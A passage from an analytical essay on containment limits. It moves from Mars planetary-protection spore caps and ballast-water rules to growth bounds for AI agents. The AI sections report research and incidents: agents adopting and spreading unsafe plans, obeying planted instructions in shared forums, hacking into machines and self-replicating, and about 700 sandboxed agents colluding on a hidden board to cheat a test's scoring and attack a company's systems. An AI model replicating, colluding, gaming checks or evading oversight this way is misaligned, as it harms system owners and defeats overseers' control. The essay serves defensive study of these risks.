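*P*g plays the same role as the escape probability did for chains with a factor above one. Engineers could measure *N*₀ and *P*s in a laboratory, but they had to guess *P*g. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) shows that estimates varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. If one organism in a hundred survives sterilisation and gets off the spacecraft, and every one of those grows, a limit of one in 10,000 allows 0.01 organisms at the start,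 which in practice means none. If only one in ten billion of them grows, the same limit allows 100 million organisms at the start.

After Viking, Mars looked much less hospitable than scientists had expected. In 1984, NASA proposed to COSPAR that a limit on spores replace the calculation. Spores are the dormant form of certain bacteria, and early planners chose them as an indicator because they are hard to kill. The current policy, COSPAR (2026), limits an ordinary Mars lander to 500,000 spores in total. At most 300,000 of these may be on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre.

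An engineer can check these limits with swabs and culture dishes without judging whether anything could grow on Mars, but whoever sets the cap has to make that judgment. COSPAR notes that the numbers evolved from the older approach and its probability limit of one in 10,000. For 500,000 spores to meet that limit, each can have at most a one in five billion chance of starting a population.

The cap is stricter where growth is more likely. In special regions, which are places on Mars where organisms from Earth might be able to multiply, a lander or the parts that touch the ground may carry only 30 spores on their surfaces. That is a ten-thousandth of the ordinary surface limit. Landers that look for living organisms have to meet a similar limit, mainly to avoid detecting organisms they brought from Earth.

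The count also leaves out most organisms. Technicians heat each sample to 80 °C for 15 minutes and count what grows in a dish within three days, so they miss anything that the heat kills or that needs different nutrients. Engineers preparing NASA's Europa Clipper mission initially assumed 60,000 viable organisms for every spore counted, although later data suggested this was too many. On the initial assumption, a lander with 500,000 spores could carry 30 billion organisms.

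### The case against multiplying uncertain factors

COSPAR kept using probabilities for moons with oceans under their ice, such as Jupiter's Europa, where growth seemed more likely. In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies advised against this. It examined a calculation from 2000 that had put the expected number of organisms growing on Europa at 0.000038, below the limit of one in 10,000. The committee judged that scientists did not know most of the factors in that calculation to within an order of magnitude.

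The calculation also multiplied the share of organisms that survive the flight by the share that survive the radiation around Jupiter, although the two are not independent. Suppose each share is one in a thousand. If the survivors of the flight are no more resistant to radiation than the rest, one in a million survives both. But the organisms that survive the flight are likely to be those that tolerate radiation. If all of them do, one in a thousand survives both, and the calculation understates the danger by a factor of a thousand.

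Organisms on the same spacecraft also land in the same place, so their chances of reaching the ocean are linked. If the spacecraft has a 1 per cent chance of landing where ice carries material down to the ocean, there is a 1 per cent chance that most of a thousand survivors could reach it and a 99 per cent chance that none could.

The committee recommended a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the spacecraft could reach a habitable place and whether organisms from Earth could multiply there. If they could not multiply, the other factors would be irrelevant. This approach avoids multiplying bad estimates, but somebody still has to decide how certain a "no" must be, and yes-or-no answers are little help in judging a mission that narrowly fails every question.

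COSPAR's 2026 policy still sets a probability limit. The chance that a mission introduces even one viable organism into a part of an icy world warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years must be less than one in 10,000. No known organism from Earth can replicate below that temperature. Under this rule, the arrival of a single viable organism counts as contamination, so mission planners can concentrate on whether one gets there and don't have to show that it would multiply. For Ganymede, another moon of Jupiter, one analysis found that material from a crashed spacecraft would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm.

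### Why NASA wants to estimate growth again

In January 2026, Benardini and colleagues argued that the present rules are not sufficient for crewed missions, for robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, or for missions that use Martian resources. A surface of 1,500 square metres with 300 spores per square metre carries 450,000 spores, which exceeds COSPAR's surface limit of 300,000. The problem is worse for crewed missions, because each person carries tens of trillions of bacteria and COSPAR accepts that astronauts cannot do everything inside closed systems.

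If arrivals cannot be capped, the safety case has to rest on poor growth after arrival. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) offers some support for this, since it treats proliferation, rather than survival, as the main source of harmful contamination. Ultraviolet light kills most exposed organisms on Mars within a day or two. Buried ones might stay dormant for thousands of years, but the surface averages about −63 °C, far too cold for them to multiply. The committee therefore considered looser limits for some landing sites, provided that wind would not carry organisms to a habitable place first.

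NASA now wants a model that estimates the probability of growth from conditions on Mars, starting with temperature and water. Experts met on 1 and 2 June 2026 to identify the most important factors and research gaps for such a model, according to *Limits of Terrestrial Life and the Probability of Growth on Mars* (Cowing, 2026). In the National Academies' *Slido summary report*, Andrew Schuerger, a speaker, wrote that most bacteria and all fungi tested so far cannot grow in the combination of low pressure, cold and lack of oxygen found on Mars. Another participant asked whether anybody was funding tests that last months or years instead of days.

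A test shorter than one generation cannot measure a multiplication factor. A microbe that took a year to divide would look inactive in a test of several days. With enough food and a factor of 1.5 per generation, one such cell could have about 640 million descendants after the 50 years for which COSPAR protects Mars.

The chance of contaminating Mars also depends on the number of missions. If each of 100 missions had a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet, the chance that at least one did so would be about 1 per cent. COSPAR originally chose its period of protection to cover 100 missions to Mars. About 24 spacecraft have reached the planet's vicinity, and only ten have landed softly, so COSPAR's panel is asking whether to revise the period.

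As of October 2026, robotic Mars landers must still meet the spore limits, missions to icy worlds have a probability limit, and crewed Mars missions have no agreed numerical limit. The *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) confirms that the European Space Agency's rules follow COSPAR's policy.

### Toxins, dangerous organisms and ballast water

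The US select agent rules allow small amounts of toxins, but their cap is effectively zero for anything that can restart growth. This includes viable organisms and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The material contains no virus, but somebody with the right equipment could make one from it.

Shipping law instead limits the concentration of organisms in discharged ballast water. Ships take on this water to stay stable and release it in other ports, along with larvae, algae and bacteria. Under the International Maritime Organization's Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004, discharged water must contain fewer than ten viable organisms per cubic metre that are at least 50 micrometres across, and fewer than ten per millilitre that are between 10 and 50 micrometres across. The convention sets separate limits for a few disease-causing or indicator bacteria,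 including the one that causes cholera.

These caps on viable organisms are far from zero. A large ship that discharges 50,000 cubic metres may release almost 500,000 of the larger organisms and 500 billion of the smaller ones. Because the limit is per volume, it does not restrict how many ships visit a port.

Suppose each of the larger organisms has a one in a billion chance of starting a lasting population. A ship at the limit then has a 0.05 per cent chance of introducing the species, and a port with 100 such ships a year can expect an introduction about every 20 years. If untreated water contains a thousand times as many organisms, each ship carrying it has a 39 per cent chance. The cap greatly delays an introduction, but it has no effect once the species has settled.

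Dilution helps more against species that need a mate. If two organisms have to meet to reproduce, cutting their density a thousandfold can cut the chance of a meeting about a millionfold. This is another case where units help one another multiply. Bacteria and many algae can multiply alone, so they don't have this handicap.

A growth bound for ballast water would require a multiplication factor for thousands of species in every port and season. Counting the organisms in discharged water is much easier, but the count still depends on growth because it covers only "viable" organisms. The code that the International Maritime Organization adopted in 2018 for approving treatment systems defines these as organisms that can produce new individuals. Ultraviolet treatment can leave an organism swimming but unable to reproduce, so this definition excludes it from the count, although a limit on all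 living organisms would include it.

The select agent rules can set the limit at zero because a laboratory can sterilise a small sample and test the result, while no ship can sterilise 50,000 cubic metres of seawater at a tolerable cost. Most organisms from a ballast tank also land in water that doesn't suit them, whereas someone who keeps a vial of anthrax can grow it in warm broth.

### When each kind of limit is workable

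A cap can enforce a growth bound if each unit must use up something countable to reproduce and there is a reliable ceiling on how many successors it gets for each one used. For Code Red, the countable thing was an attempted address, and the ceiling was *p*. Uranium and vaccination limits instead act on the surroundings, so that too many neutrons leak out or too few people can catch the disease for growth to continue. In all of these cases, someone has already estimated the multiplication factor, so people who follow the cap don't have to.

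The cap has to hold for every unit in the chain, including successors that nobody has found yet. An operator can ensure this in a fuel plant, and so can an administrator in a company network if no machine is exempt. It is much harder once the replicator has left the places its regulator controls. A regulator has to enforce a cap on arrivals only at the point of entry, such as the launch pad or the outlet of a ballast tank, so this kind of cap is attractive where nobody can control what happens afterwards.

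A cap on arrivals by itself is workable only if each unit is very unlikely to escape. If *N* units arrive on each of *n* occasions, and each has a small chance *ε* of starting a lasting population, the risk is at most

*nNε*

If the factor is well above one everywhere, *ε* is far too large for this kind of cap to work. An *ε* of one in a billion is plausible only if nearly all units land where they cannot multiply, so the cap is a poor defence against anyone who can choose where to release them. If even one escape would be intolerable and *ε* could be large, the cap has to be zero, as it is for select agents.

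Mistakes have different effects under the two kinds of cap. If *ε* is twice as high as the regulator thought, the risk roughly doubles, but if *p* is twice as high, a worm whose factor was supposed to be 0.83 has a factor of 1.66, and outbreaks that should have ended can spread to most of the vulnerable machines. A cap that enforces a growth bound therefore needs a margin for errors in the conversion as well as in the count. No margin helps when *ε* is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude, as *P*g once was. A regulator in that position has to keep arrivals as close to zero as the technology allows or learn more about growth before permitting them.

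## What is known about multiplication factors for AI agents

AI agents can multiply in two ways. An agent can install a working copy of its own model on another machine, or it can pass on instructions and plans that other agents follow. Researchers have tested parts of both processes in laboratories, but apparently nobody has measured the multiplication factor for either under real conditions. Anyone who sets a growth bound for agents today therefore has to guess these factors, much as the planners of the early Mars missions had to guess how well microbes would grow there.

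### Copies and instructions

When a model copies itself, a successor is a new running copy that can make copies of its own. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, also require the copy to work without the original, so that shutting down one doesn't stop the other. This rules out agents that reach a commercial model over the internet, because even if they duplicate their own software, every duplicate stops when the company switches off its server. A generation is the time from when a copy starts working to when one of its own copies does.

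When instructions spread, a successor is another agent that adopts an unsafe plan and passes it on. An agent that reads the plan but ignores it, or acts on it without passing it on, is not a successor. Wu and colleagues count sessions rather than models because the plan exists only in the text that the agent is working from. A session is one run of an agent with its own history, and the same model can follow an unsafe plan in one session while working normally in others. A generation runs from one session's adoption of the plan to the next session's.

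Illicit copies of an agent and plans passed between agents spread separately, so a growth bound on one doesn't limit the other. Resetting every session leaves illicit copies running on other machines, and deleting the copies leaves the plan in any shared file where agents can find it. The "recursive reproduction number" in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, not how many copies exist.

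### An epidemic model of unsafe plans

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab describe three processes. An agent occasionally comes up with an unsafe plan during an ordinary task. Other agents that receive the plan may adopt it. A session stops spreading it when the agent corrects itself or someone isolates or resets the session. How often agents originate such plans determines the number of introductions, but only adoption, contact and recovery affect the multiplication factor.

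Each entry in their next-generation matrix is the rate at which a session of one type passes material to sessions of another type, divided by the rate at which such sessions recover, and multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. If all sessions are alike, the matrix reduces to

*R* = *dq*

where *d* is the average number of sessions that an unsafe session reaches before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the plan. If an unsafe session contacts two others an hour and lasts 90 minutes on average, *d* is 3, and *R* is below one only if *q* is below a third.

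To study adoption, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 administrative and technical tasks, such as handling refunds, releasing software and sending medical messages. Each task offers the agent one harmful action and one safe way to finish. In the normal condition, the agent gets a legitimate request. In the second, it gets a harmful request directly. In the third, it gets the history of another model that has started on the harmful request and is about to take the harmful action. The only new instruction is to continue. A log outside the agent's control records what it does.

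The table gives the share of tasks in which each model carried out the harmful action. For illustration, the last column treats the share after an unsafe history as if it were *q*.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | After an unsafe history | *d* at which *R* reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 1.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 1.82 |
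| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.50 |

A developer who tested only normal tasks would have found all four models nearly harmless. Tests with direct requests would also have been misleading, since DeepSeek V4 Flash was more than twice as likely to cause harm when another model had already begun the work than when asked directly. With a growth bound of 0.9, the highest permitted *d*, the average number of other sessions an unsafe session can reach, would be 2.25 for the most resistant model and 0.95 for the least resistant one.

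Wu and colleagues did not measure *d*. They state that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and *R* would require experiments on whole groups of agents, with records of what each session read and how it then behaved. Their results therefore cannot show whether any real group of agents is above or below the threshold.

The harm rates also only approximate *q*. An agent can pass on a plan without acting on it, which would make *q* higher than the harm rate, or act on it without passing it on, which would make *q* lower. Each model attempted each task only once per condition. If the 20 tasks were a random sample, eight harmful outcomes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A cautious verifier would then keep *d* for the most resistant model below 1.65 instead of 2.5, before adding any further margin.

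How much of the history an agent receives seems to strongly affect whether it causes harm. When histories were cut off partway through, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm in 60 attempts, although it finished no tasks safely. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in six of 60 attempts, and in all six the shortened history still contained a complete action. If this pattern holds more widely, operators could lower *q* by removing unfinished actions from anything one agent hands to another. Nobody has tested this yet, and the histories that contained a complete action were not chosen at random.

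In their model, a session that recovers does not become immune, so an outbreak may not run out of targets the way a measles outbreak does. Suppose *R* is 1.5, agents contact one another at random, and every session can adopt the plan again as soon as somebody resets it. Growth stops when a third of the sessions are unsafe, because each unsafe session then converts 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 other session. The number of unsafe sessions can stay at that level indefinitely.

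The contact rate may also be higher than operators think. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that researchers commonly use to test AI agents. In one, separate containers (isolated software environments) shared a network by default, and the team could pass fresh information between them. Disabling the receiving container's network stopped this. An operator who assumed that separate containers could not communicate would have set *d* to zero.

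### Channels that reach everyone

Many groups of agents share a forum or a news feed. For such channels, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses almost the same formula, *R* = *kp*, where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader both follows it and passes it on. The paper takes *p* from published tests of how often models obey instructions planted in outside material. The most resistant model in one set of tests obeyed them 10.7 per cent of the time, so *R* exceeds one if a message has ten readers. A single compromised agent then has a 14 per cent chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out in the mathematical model. With 20 readers, the chance is 85 per cent.

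If every agent reads every post, each message in a forum of *n* agents has *n* − 1 readers, and the factor is

*R* = *p*(*n* − 1)

In this kind of channel, adding agents raises *R* even if no agent becomes easier to persuade. A growth bound of 0.9 allows at most nine members when *p* is 10.7 per cent, and 901 when *p* is 0.1 per cent. The bound therefore amounts to a cap on membership, and an operator who doubles the number of agents has to roughly halve *p* to keep *R* the same.

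These calculations probably overstate sustained growth. The published rates count agents that obey an instruction, whether or not they would pass it on, so Wang and Saxena treat them as upper reference points. The formula also assumes that each message finds new readers, but in a forum the second post reaches the same agents as the first. The danger in a forum is therefore mostly in the first generation. With 1,200 members and a rate of 10.7 per cent, one post would convert about 128 agents at once. The AgentWorm paper of March 2026 estimates the multiplication factor at 21 to 32, but it uses assumed contact and clean-up rates.

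A shared channel can also do great harm when nothing multiplies. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with up to several hundred trading agents whose decisions followed those of real language models. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold their entire holdings within minutes. No agent had learned to sell from another, so the multiplication factor for instructions was zero. When the agents traded at irregular intervals, the market crashed in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents and 97 per cent of runs with 600.

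Prices can amplify the effect even when no agent is compromised. An outside shock that would have lowered the price by 9.2 per cent lowered it by 17.3 per cent when 400 agents sold on falling prices, because sales led to more sales. A familiar safeguard, a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss, made this much worse. The price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the rule for more agents. Wang and Saxena recommend that an agent which reaches its loss limit should stop trading instead. More generally, an emergency measure can raise the multiplication factor if it acts through the same channel as the harm.

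### Tests of self-replication

Pan and colleagues asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves and gave each ten attempts. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. All the copying took place between virtual machines on one server, and the systems had access to the target machine from the start.

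*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a target before they could install a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. According to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, in one run it spread in a chain across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. The researchers had deliberately given the computers security flaws.

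The multiplication factor is the success rate multiplied by the number of suitable machines that a copy attacks before somebody removes it. A success rate of 33 per cent therefore gives a factor of 0.33 if each copy attacks one machine, and 1.3 if each attacks four. In the experiment, the researchers decided how many targets there were. On the open internet, the number depends on how many machines have both a usable flaw and enough memory to run the model, and on how quickly their owners notice the intrusion.

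Palisade's highest success rate, 81 per cent, is even less relevant to long-run growth. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved it by installing a Qwen model, because Claude's own weights are not public. Claude and Qwen are therefore two types in a next-generation matrix. Since Qwen copies never produce Claude copies, the spectral radius depends only on how well Qwen copies itself, while Claude's skill affects how many chains start.

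Outside experts doubt that the results would carry over to well-defended networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new copy would be hard to miss. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the most powerful models cannot feasibly replicate at present because they need so much computing power.

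Small models avoid part of this problem. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on cheap household devices with models of up to 30 billion parameters. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), the researchers left out the break-in, which earlier work had covered, and focused on whether a model could get itself running on a device it had never seen. GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle and reached all eight machines of a test network in four out of five runs. But Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that these machines were emulated and could be entered without authentication, and that Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading by itself among real consumer devices.

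*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) also reports critics' objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, the new installations would not count as successors under Pan and colleagues' definition, because they would stop working without that model.

Reaching all eight machines also gives no estimate of *R*. If the first machine was one of the eight, the eight copies had seven successors, an average of 0.875 each, but copying stopped because the network had no more machines. As with finished chains of infections, this average is below one whatever the true factor was.

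Anthropic also found that when copies of a nine-billion-parameter model passed notes about what had worked to the next generation, their success rate at setting up the software rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. If everything else stayed the same, a multiplication factor of 0.6 in the first generation would rise to between 0.81 and 1.12 in later ones. Inherited notes could therefore push the factor above one, as mutations can, without any change to the model's weights.

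The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's forecast that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic also expects such systems to replicate slowly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that AI systems could not yet combine all the necessary abilities over long periods in real environments. Palisade's chain of copies has since combined several of them, though only for a few hours and on prepared targets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It weighs two studies from 2025 with conflicting findings, neither of which shows a model replicating over a sustained period while acquiring resources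 and avoiding detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked together to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

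The incident shows that agents with separate tasks and sandboxes can find a common channel, and that a large share of them may join a harmful project there. It doesn't show what the multiplication factor was. The earlier formula for the final size of an outbreak can't provide a valid estimate, because it assumes that every agent joined after contact with another one. The 700 agents are 58 per cent of the board's users, and putting that share into the formula would give a meaningless *R* of 1.5.

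Wu and colleagues say the agents may instead have reached the same idea independently, or similar tasks may have led them to it. If all 700 had thought of the attack by themselves, the multiplication factor would have been zero. The total would also have been 700 if one agent had persuaded the other 699 with a post, giving that agent 699 successors and the rest none, or if each agent had recruited one other in a long chain of private messages.

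The roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack are just as hard to interpret. Some may never have read about it. At least one did and refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation. To estimate *q*, an investigator would need to know how many agents saw the plan before they had any part in it, and how many similar agents would have attempted the same thing without seeing the plan.

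The incident makes it hard to argue that *d* is always small. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and agents that start work days later can still read each message on a board. Wu and colleagues also describe a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. An operator that deletes its own agents' records may be unable to remove what they wrote on other people's websites.

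### Limits that operators can enforce now

Operators can control *d* better than *q*. Training and filters can lower the chance that an agent adopts an unsafe plan, but an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. Wang and Saxena report tests in which attacks designed to adapt to a model's defences succeeded 63 per cent of the time against one leading model and 93 per cent against another. At those rates, two readers per message are enough for growth. A verifier who wants a bound that holds against such an attacker should assume that *q* is one and require *d* itself to stay below 0.9.

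The most direct way to reduce *d* is to isolate runs from each other. An operator can give each run its own network and storage, or no network at all, and can test the isolation by leaving a fresh marker in one run and trying to read it from another. For tasks that agents can do alone, this is already possible with little effort. In Matsuoka's hypothetical example, isolation and related measures reduced the spectral radius to 0.381, which gives an idea of how much they might help. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the isolation has to cover every outside website where agents can write, as well as the operator's own machines.

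Where agents have to cooperate, the operator can limit how many others each session may write to. The software that delivers the messages can enforce this limit without interpreting them. If each session may write to only one recipient, an unsafe plan can travel along a chain but cannot branch, so *R* is at most *q*. This severely restricts a team of agents, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which measures against spreading also impaired cooperation. A limit on the number of steps is less restrictive. If each agent may write to three others and a plan can travel at most four steps, it reaches no more than 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents. The delivery software would have to keep the count, since an agent could restart the plan as a new message.

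Forced expiry reduces *d* by shortening the time an unsafe session has to spread its plan. If the session contacts others at a steady rate, it can reach half as many if every session ends after one hour instead of two. Memories and shared files also have to expire, because a plan that an agent has saved to a file can reach new sessions long after the agent's own session has ended.

Limits on credentials control harmful actions rather than messages. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) considers agents that create assistants, which may create more assistants. Most work in a sandbox where they can do no serious harm, and only some receive authority to act outside it, for example to release software. Wang's "authority reproduction number" counts only successors that receive this authority. If each authorised agent creates ten assistants on average and 8 per cent of them receive authority,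 this number is 0.8, although the total number of agents can grow without limit. One authorised agent then leads to an average of five authorised agents, including itself.

The authority reproduction number is the average number of further agents that each agent authorises. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the number it authorises follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 0.5 per cent at a reproduction number of 0.8, and over 4 per cent at exactly one. Above one, making each agent safer is no longer enough, because the chain of authorised agents may never end. At 1.5, the chain never ends in about 58 per cent of cases, so the chance of a catastrophe stays at about 58 per cent or more however small the risk per agent.

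Wang also proposes a quantity cap that works at any growth rate. The first agent receives a fixed budget of risk, say a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Every approved action uses up part of it, and agents can divide what is left among their successors but cannot copy it. The total risk stays within 1 per cent if the estimate for each action is correct. That condition is hard to meet. If half of all possible actions are safe and half have a 2 per cent chance of causing harm, an estimate of 1 per cent is right on average but too low for an agent that requests approval mainly for the dangerous half. Wang has tested the scheme only in calculations and simulations.

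Computing power can serve as a budget of the same kind inside a data centre. If a copy can run only on processors that the operator has assigned to its parent, the number of copies has a ceiling, whatever the agents attempt. Obstacles outside the data centre are weaker. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* notes that renting a server usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, but neither stops an agent that breaks into a machine. Memory is a physical limit that such an agent still faces. In Anthropic's experiments, a 26-billion-parameter model did not fit on one television box and had to run across all 15, so each complete copy needed a group of devices.

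Nobody can force a copy on a stranger's television box to expire, but internet providers can cut off infected customers. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that this cleared 92 per cent of infections with Mirai, an earlier piece of malware that spread among household devices, within 14 days. At a constant rate, providers would clear half of all infected devices in about 92 hours. Suppose that a copy works on one successor at a time, that every attempt succeeds, and that the copy has a chance *s* of surviving each set-up. It then has *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … successors on average, so that

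*R* = *s*/(1 − *s*)

The multiplication factor is below one if *s* is less than a half, so a set-up has to take longer than 92 hours. Volny gives set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model in Anthropic's experiments, which correspond to factors of 4.3 to 2.1, and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one, which correspond to factors of 1.4 to 0.5. Failed attempts would lower these factors, while working on several devices at once would raise them. Providers would also have to recognise the infection from the start, and Anthropic's researchers expect such networks to adapt to countermeasures. If set-up times fell to an hour, which may be possible on powerful computers judging by Palisade's chain, clean-up at this speed would have almost no effect.

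Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whom Albeu quotes, thinks unauthorised copying may be most likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers have the necessary processors and software, and nobody there would notice a large model from its heavy memory use alone. The multiplication factor may be highest on these servers, but a single operator can also control their networks, credentials and processors.
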